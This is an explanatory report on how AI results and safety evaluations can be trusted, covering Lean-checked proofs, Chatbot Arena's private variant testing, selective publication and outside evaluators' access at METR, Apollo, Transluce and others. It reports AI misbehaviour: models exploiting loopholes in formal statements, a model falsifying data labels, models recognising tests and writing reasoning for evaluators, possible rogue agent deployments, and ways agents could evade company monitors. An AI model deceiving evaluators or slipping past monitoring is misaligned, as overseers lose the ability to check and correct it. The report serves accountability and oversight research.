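OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

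Anyone can run the code for those roughly 325 manuscripts, so it hardly matters that the company that built the model also announced the results. For the other 400 or so, readers need experts to check the work. First Proof used about 60 working days of mathematicians' time on at most 40 answers. At the same rate, 400 manuscripts would take about 600 working days, and many would need specialists who are hard to find. A tired referee can also miss a sign error that Lean would catch, provided the faulty step is part of the formal proof.

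Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 gives 0. The formula (n − m) + m = n, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, is then false for n = 2 and m = 3, and Lean would accept a disproof of it. A model searching for any proof that passes could find such a loophole, without any intent to cheat, and leave the real problem unsolved.

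Someone has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions behind it, with the original problem. They should also have Lean list the axioms the proof relies on, because an author can add an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove. These checks are usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but they require someone who knows both Lean and the subject. On a benchmark like Epoch's, the creators write the statements before any model attempts them, and outsiders can inspect the statements. When a developer writes both the statement and the proof, readers have more reason to check the statement themselves.

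Mathematicians still have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters. A count of 372 problems gives a famous conjecture the same weight as a minor question, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

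## Who decides which results the public sees?

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, leaves the grading to the public, so a developer can't choose a friendly grader. Millions of visitors compare models' answers and vote, and the site ranks the models by those votes. But the company behind the site and the developers it works with decide which models' ratings become public, which can distort the ranking even if every vote is honest.

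### From votes to a rating

The site calls each comparison a battle, and a visitor who can't choose between the two unnamed models can declare a tie. An average of wins would overrate a model that mostly faced weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also used to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 three times out of four. The Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

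The published rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled as in chess so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles, and one with a 30-point lead wins about 54%.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided they are linked through shared opponents. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, and that visitors keep asking roughly the same kinds of question.

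### Meta's 27 unreleased models

Developers can test models on the Arena under code names before release and get the ratings privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that a few large companies were using this private testing to gain an unfair advantage. They assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers.

The Arena removes private models from the data it releases. To find them, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43. They found no private models from academic labs. A model can be wrong about its own maker, so these counts are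 approximate.

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said the study began when they suspected the Arena of showing Cohere's Aya Expanse model to voters too rarely. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI, one of the non-profit labs that the paper describes as disadvantaged. These authors therefore had a motive to find unfairness, and the Arena had a motive to deny it.

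### How much luck can add

Suppose all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good, and each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant would appear about 30 points better than it is. If a developer tested only one model and published the result, its rating would not be inflated on average.

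The size of the error depends mainly on the number of votes. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. With n votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 50/√n percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n points. An error of 15 points corresponds to about 540 votes. This table shows the average bonus for the best of several equally good variants, ignoring ties:

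| Variants tested | 540 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 23 points | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 30 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 34 points | 25 points | 14 points |

The company, then called LMArena, published a rebuttal. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

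Singh and colleagues got much larger numbers from a simulation, but they report them inconsistently. In one summary they write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. By the same arithmetic as above, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism because the assumed spread determines the result.

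In a live experiment, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's correct, because with intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who tests several variants and publishes the best is exploiting that noise.

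In a second trial, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real.

The selection effect is easier to defend when the variants really differ. Suppose their true ratings varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, on top of the 15 points of random error. The best of 27 would then appear about 42 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead would be real. LMArena argues that finding the best variant this way benefits both developers and users.

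The company also says that the part of a rating due to luck disappears as new votes come in. If a model carried a 30-point bonus from its first 540 votes and then received 2,000 new ones, the bonus would shrink to about 6 points, even with the old votes still counted. This answers the concern well for someone choosing a model a month after launch, but less well for launch day, when a record rating attracts the most attention.

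Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta gained in practice, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' ratings.

### The Llama 4 that topped Llama 4

Fresh votes also can't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. They then noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

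The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could compare the two versions' styles. It said Meta's custom version appeared to have been optimised for human approval. The experimental model may well have been one of the 27 variants, but luck wasn't the main problem, because voters did seem to prefer its answers. Another 10,000 votes would probably have confirmed its high rating, but people would still have learned little about the Llama 4 they could download.

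Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a rating listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the rating until it can test the released one.

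That version of the policy still let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. A developer could have used the prompt to make a model chattier on the Arena than elsewhere. The sentence allowing this is missing from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of the policy because it also covers the site's new agent mode.

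### Who gets the data, and who gets removed

A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model. If a third party hosts the model, the developer usually has to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the records involving that model. Developers whose models appear more often can learn more about what voters ask.

Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also says that its calculations correct for unequal sampling. That correction can keep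 the ratings fair, but smaller developers still receive less data.

Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They also trained three versions of a Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, these versions beat a small Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with the 30% mix and 65.9% with the 70% mix.

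Singh and colleagues describe the rise in win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena disputed its relevance because an AI judge, not human voters, picked the winners. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate very closely with the Arena's, but a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The gain would equal about 200 rating points on the Arena's scale, and nobody has shown that voters would reward the training nearly that much. Some benefit is still likely, since the Arena says it shares conversation data with developers to help them improve unreleased models.

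The paper's other complaint was about models the Arena had stopped showing to voters. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as "silently" retired, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. These two figures add up to 252, so at least nine models must have been in both groups, and "silently" can't be right for all 205. The Arena removed about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference.

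Removing a model can affect other models' ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles between four models, mostly on one type of task, and then 1,000 mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. The mix of prompts on the real Arena has also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But Singh and colleagues made up the simulation's win rates, including one model that beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that removals could distort the Arena's ranking, but not whether they did.

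### What the Arena denied, and what it changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy of favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study.

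The company's figure of nine includes image models, and Meta had 43 when counted the same way. LMArena also promised to say explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests the old policy hadn't made that clear, so smaller developers could easily have missed the opportunity without anyone meaning to exclude them.

Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The lower figure excludes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which aren't fully open source. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

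The Arena has acted on several criticisms. It now keeps a public list of retired models. It had planned to mark ratings as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The current policy is stricter in one respect, because it applies to any model tested anonymously before release, but it requires only "enough" new votes, without specifying a number.

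The company did not accept the two proposals that would have done most to stop selective publication. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's rating permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model before testing is finished. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so in up to 80%, visitors may be helping to rate an unreleased model whose result they might never see.

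### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The Next Web (2026) reports that it became a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 dispute. Its founders are Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive; Wei-Lin Chiang; and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded the software company Databricks. Preqin's *Arena* gives the company's legal name as Arena Intelligence, Inc.

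The Arena raised $100 million in its first funding round in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. LMArena announced that the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and others. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

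The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers that pay the Arena to evaluate models. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos announced that the company's annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of launching its service for businesses. He thanked the site's visitors for more than 82 million votes, which he said "sustain a free and independent platform". Visitors supply the prompts and judgments for free, while some of the companies whose models they judge pay the Arena.

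### What a launch announcement can leave out

Developers can choose among results outside the Arena's private tests too. A company that runs its own tests can leave a whole benchmark out of its announcement, and outsiders may never know it ran that benchmark.

Suppose two companies have equally good models and both run the same 20 benchmarks. By chance, each model would come out ahead on about ten. Each company could then publish a table of only the benchmarks its model won, and every number in both tables would be correct. Readers can guard against this a little by comparing a company's new table with the one from its previous launch and asking why any benchmarks were dropped. The company may have a good reason. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it published an audit of the benchmark's faulty tests.

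Safety reports are easier to monitor, because readers can see when one is missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which describes the model's evaluations and limits, until April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. These cases don't show that any company was hiding a bad result, but a company that had one could likewise delay its report until after the launch.

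A single result left out of a published report is much harder to detect than a missing report, so the best evidence of what developers leave out comes from cases where someone else holds the records, as on the Arena. Even then, an outside evaluator may have signed an agreement that restricts what it can publish.

### Rules against selective publication

A test's operator can decide whether to publish a result before anyone knows the score. The Arena does this for models that are already public. Once testing starts, neither the company that runs the Arena nor the model's developer can stop it, and the rating will be published. But a developer can still be selective before release, when the rule doesn't apply.

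ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and for an already public model within 30 days of the end of testing. It accepts money and computing credits from AI companies, but says that no sponsor can delay, edit or withhold a result, or impose a further embargo. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about testing its models or publishing the results.

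This rule is much better than the Arena's, but it has two gaps. A month is long enough for most of the launch coverage to pass before a disappointing score comes out. And the 30 days never begin if a model isn't released, so a developer could in theory have several candidates tested and release only the best. ARC Prize tries to discourage this by telling developers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. The high cost of a run also discourages it, but the policy doesn't limit the number of candidates.

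Registration would close the second gap. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that weren't registered before the first patient enrolled, so that researchers can't quietly drop a trial that fails. Before starting an AI evaluation, the tester would register the model version, the test, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring plan and a date for publishing the result.

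A register of test runs works poorly for a public benchmark that a developer runs on its own computers, because the developer can run the test in secret and register only the runs it likes. It works much better when an outside organisation holds the test or operates the site, because the developer can't get a score without that organisation knowing. The Arena already knows about every variant it has tested, so it could keep a complete register with very little extra work.

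Developers have a legitimate reason to keep unreleased products secret, but a register doesn't have to reveal them. The operator could publish a cryptographic hash of each plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the plan but lets anyone check later whether it has changed. The register would also have to show how many plans each developer had filed. Otherwise a company could file 27 plans and reveal only the one with the best result, and readers wouldn't know about the other 26.

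## What do outside safety evaluators get to see, and on whose terms?

A benchmark creator can measure a model's skill at mathematics by sending it questions. Safety evaluators have a harder job because they want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it and whether its developer would notice if it misbehaved. They can learn only part of this by questioning the finished model. For the rest, they need access that only the developer can give, and developers attach conditions to it, including limits on what evaluators may publish.

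### METR's agreements with developers

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The terms have changed a lot since its first tests, on unreleased versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It never had the final version of GPT-4, and it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on METR's own examples). In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

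By 2025 evaluators were seeing more. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that outside testers of o3, including METR, received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. METR could publish its results by then, but some agreements required it to submit certain reports to the company for approval first. A company can influence a report this way without ever withholding approval, because the evaluator knows in advance which sentences the company will object to.

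The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* dropped the approval requirement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and about how fast their models were improving.

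METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public one. No company could veto the public report. METR sent all four companies a draft a week before planned publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but thought the agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment very resistant to the companies' security measures.

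These terms were much better than the earlier ones, but METR says they weren't designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently before approving its material, so a fifth may have joined and left without readers knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it didn't note the removal of some interesting details. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

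METR also keeps developers' secrets from most of its own staff. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. This reduces the risk of a leak, but fewer colleagues can question the work before it comes out.

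### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three kinds. One is black-box access, where an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

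Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator can see some of the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can both read and change the activations, and can use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

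Charnock and colleagues then combine each kind of access with an amount of information from the developer, giving three levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. The last two columns of this table give an example of a conclusion that an evaluator could support at each level, and one that would need more access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion it rules out |
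|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | The model can carry out this cyberattack | The model couldn't carry out this attack even with further training |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | The model still fails after training on similar attacks | The model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test |
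| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | The model still behaves well after evaluators suppress its internal signs of recognising a test | The company's monitors would catch the model misbehaving in daily use |

At AL1, a single success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor. Fine-tuning makes a failure more informative because it can bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal.

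Token probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the chance of that reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This gives only a minimum probability for the behaviour, because the model could express the same dangerous content in many other ways.

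Even at AL3, the evaluator studies only a model and a set of documents. Whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent depends on which computers it covers and what staff do when it raises an alarm, and the documents may not match how the system works in practice.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They argue that evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't design new tests, build a good harness or rerun failed tests. Such evaluators can find obvious problems but will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

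Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. It had a near-final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing window was short and Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples.

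More days would have helped by letting Apollo try scenarios that looked less like tests, but they wouldn't have solved the problem on their own. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in what was supposed to be its private reasoning. If a model writes its reasoning for an audience, evaluators can't rely on that reasoning to predict what it would do unobserved. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that this is why evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo would benefit from such access itself, but its results support the argument.

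When a developer won't show evaluators its internal results, it can still confirm that those results don't contradict the evaluators' findings. OpenAI gave METR a statement like this for an evaluation in 2025. Such a statement is easy for the developer to provide and could reveal that the evaluators badly underestimated an ability, but the evaluators have to trust that it is true.

### Why developers limit access

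The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the companies' reasons in a report on third-party assessments. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing trade secrets or sharing infrastructure that the company can't share securely. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

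The security worries are reasonable. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone with access to token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design. Someone who stole an evaluator's login to a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several developers might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this with accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything evaluators do, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying them.

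Security concerns explain limits on the depth of access better than they explain short deadlines, because an evaluator who has already spent a week with a model probably learns few additional trade secrets in the fourth week. Launch schedules are a more likely cause of the short deadlines. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long evaluations could delay a release, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Developers can reduce this mismatch by giving evaluators an early version and then the final one, as OpenAI did with o3.

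In the Forum's account, developers also make most of the decisions. The Forum says they bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer that prefers not to find a problem could make the same choices and give the same explanation.

### Moving the evaluators inside

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and on its computers, so secrets don't have to leave the building. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

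METR made the first such attempt at an AI company in March 2026. It reported that month that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so a monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Even white-box access to the model wouldn't have revealed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

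In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies began to make public promises about access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues describe as an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

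On 18 September more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on how to make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
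- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- The company must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their money.
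- Evaluators must have access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and other organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they stand to gain from wider access. The conditions would still be sensible if other people did the evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues turn similar principles into a working design. They want embedded evaluators to start with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason. A named senior employee would be responsible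 for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. Charnock and colleagues think the worst cases should eventually go to a government body.

They also answer developers' worries about what evaluators might overhear or take away. The company could seat evaluators away from unrelated work, check their notes before they leave and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. With rules like these, an evaluator could be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move there directly.

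The legal and reputational risk is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a plaintiff might similarly obtain an evaluator's findings. While embedding is voluntary, only companies that admit evaluators take this risk. Charnock and colleagues mention one way to reassure developers, a clause that would let them withdraw before the evaluators publish. That would be a bad trade, because it would recreate the silent exit in METR's pilot, and a company would have the most reason to use it when the findings were worst.

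### What OpenAI agreed to

According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

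Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its agreement in some detail. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that meet some of the letter's demands and fall short of others:

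| Demand in the open letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Direct contact with the board | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it |
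| Protection from retaliation | Transluce's summary of the terms mentions none |
| Access equal to senior staff's | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests |

The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so the public has good reason to want to know about these models. Transluce will study at least one of them, but only the board's committee and OpenAI will read its findings.

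Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's terms, under which OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

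METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.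 Under those terms, an employee is unlikely to raise a concern that management would prefer to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. The November agreements improve on three days with a nearly finished model, but they don't fulfil what Altman promised in September.

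Anthropic has also let outsiders study its internal work. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field.

### Is access evidence?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to these access arrangements. Evaluators could spend months inside a company and still be unable to support a firm conclusion if the company decides what they see or there is too much material to check.

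Both problems affected the Hugging Face investigation. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR had earlier faced a related problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. For many claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

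Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods used to align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, strong tests didn't produce it, it never happened during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning that led to it.

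This is a good approach, but some of the claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a month, and evaluators check 3,000 at random and find no attempt at subversion. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 1,000 attempts a month. Evaluators can do better by focusing on tasks that the company's monitors have flagged, but then they depend on the monitors. METR found at Anthropic that changing one setting could keep activity from reaching the monitors, so evaluators also need the raw logs and a way to check that nothing is missing from them.

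A list of claims could also leave out problems that nobody has thought of. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for these too. To do that, evaluators need to be free to follow up on something odd, which is difficult if the company must approve each request.

Evaluators can get strong evidence when they have access to a real system. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by two researchers with deep access, one from METR and one from Redwood. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that reinforcement learning runs weren't monitored when the testing began. They couldn't have learned that by prompting a finished model. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

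### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Evaluators who need a company's permission for their next project have a reason to be less critical of the company in the current one. METR acknowledges that it relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It was one reason METR offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal, but an evaluator that didn't depend on companies' cooperation might have investigated them further.

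One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". In a LessWrong discussion of *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a commenter found evaluators' fear of losing access if they spoke out a better criticism than their personal ties to AI companies. Embedding evaluators in the companies could make this dependence worse, because they would have more access to lose and would spend every day with the people they were judging.

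METR replies that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. There is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company and keep working with it. Apollo said in September that its tests of GPT-6 Astra provided no substantial evidence of alignment, and METR published the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in October. OpenAI signed agreements with both in November. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it what either organisation decided not to publish.

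In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its published list of evaluations includes no Anthropic model since then, though it has kept testing models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic may have been unhappy with the refusal, or Apollo may have thought that further tests on the same terms would be pointless. Outsiders cannot tell why, because companies can choose their evaluators.

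Fixed terms would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. If a contract guaranteed access for two years, a company couldn't quietly end the relationship after one bad report. Using several evaluators would also help, since a company would find it harder to punish one for a finding the others had confirmed. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication, and that time needs a fixed limit too. A short delay makes sense for an exploitable security hole, but METR's October report described OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

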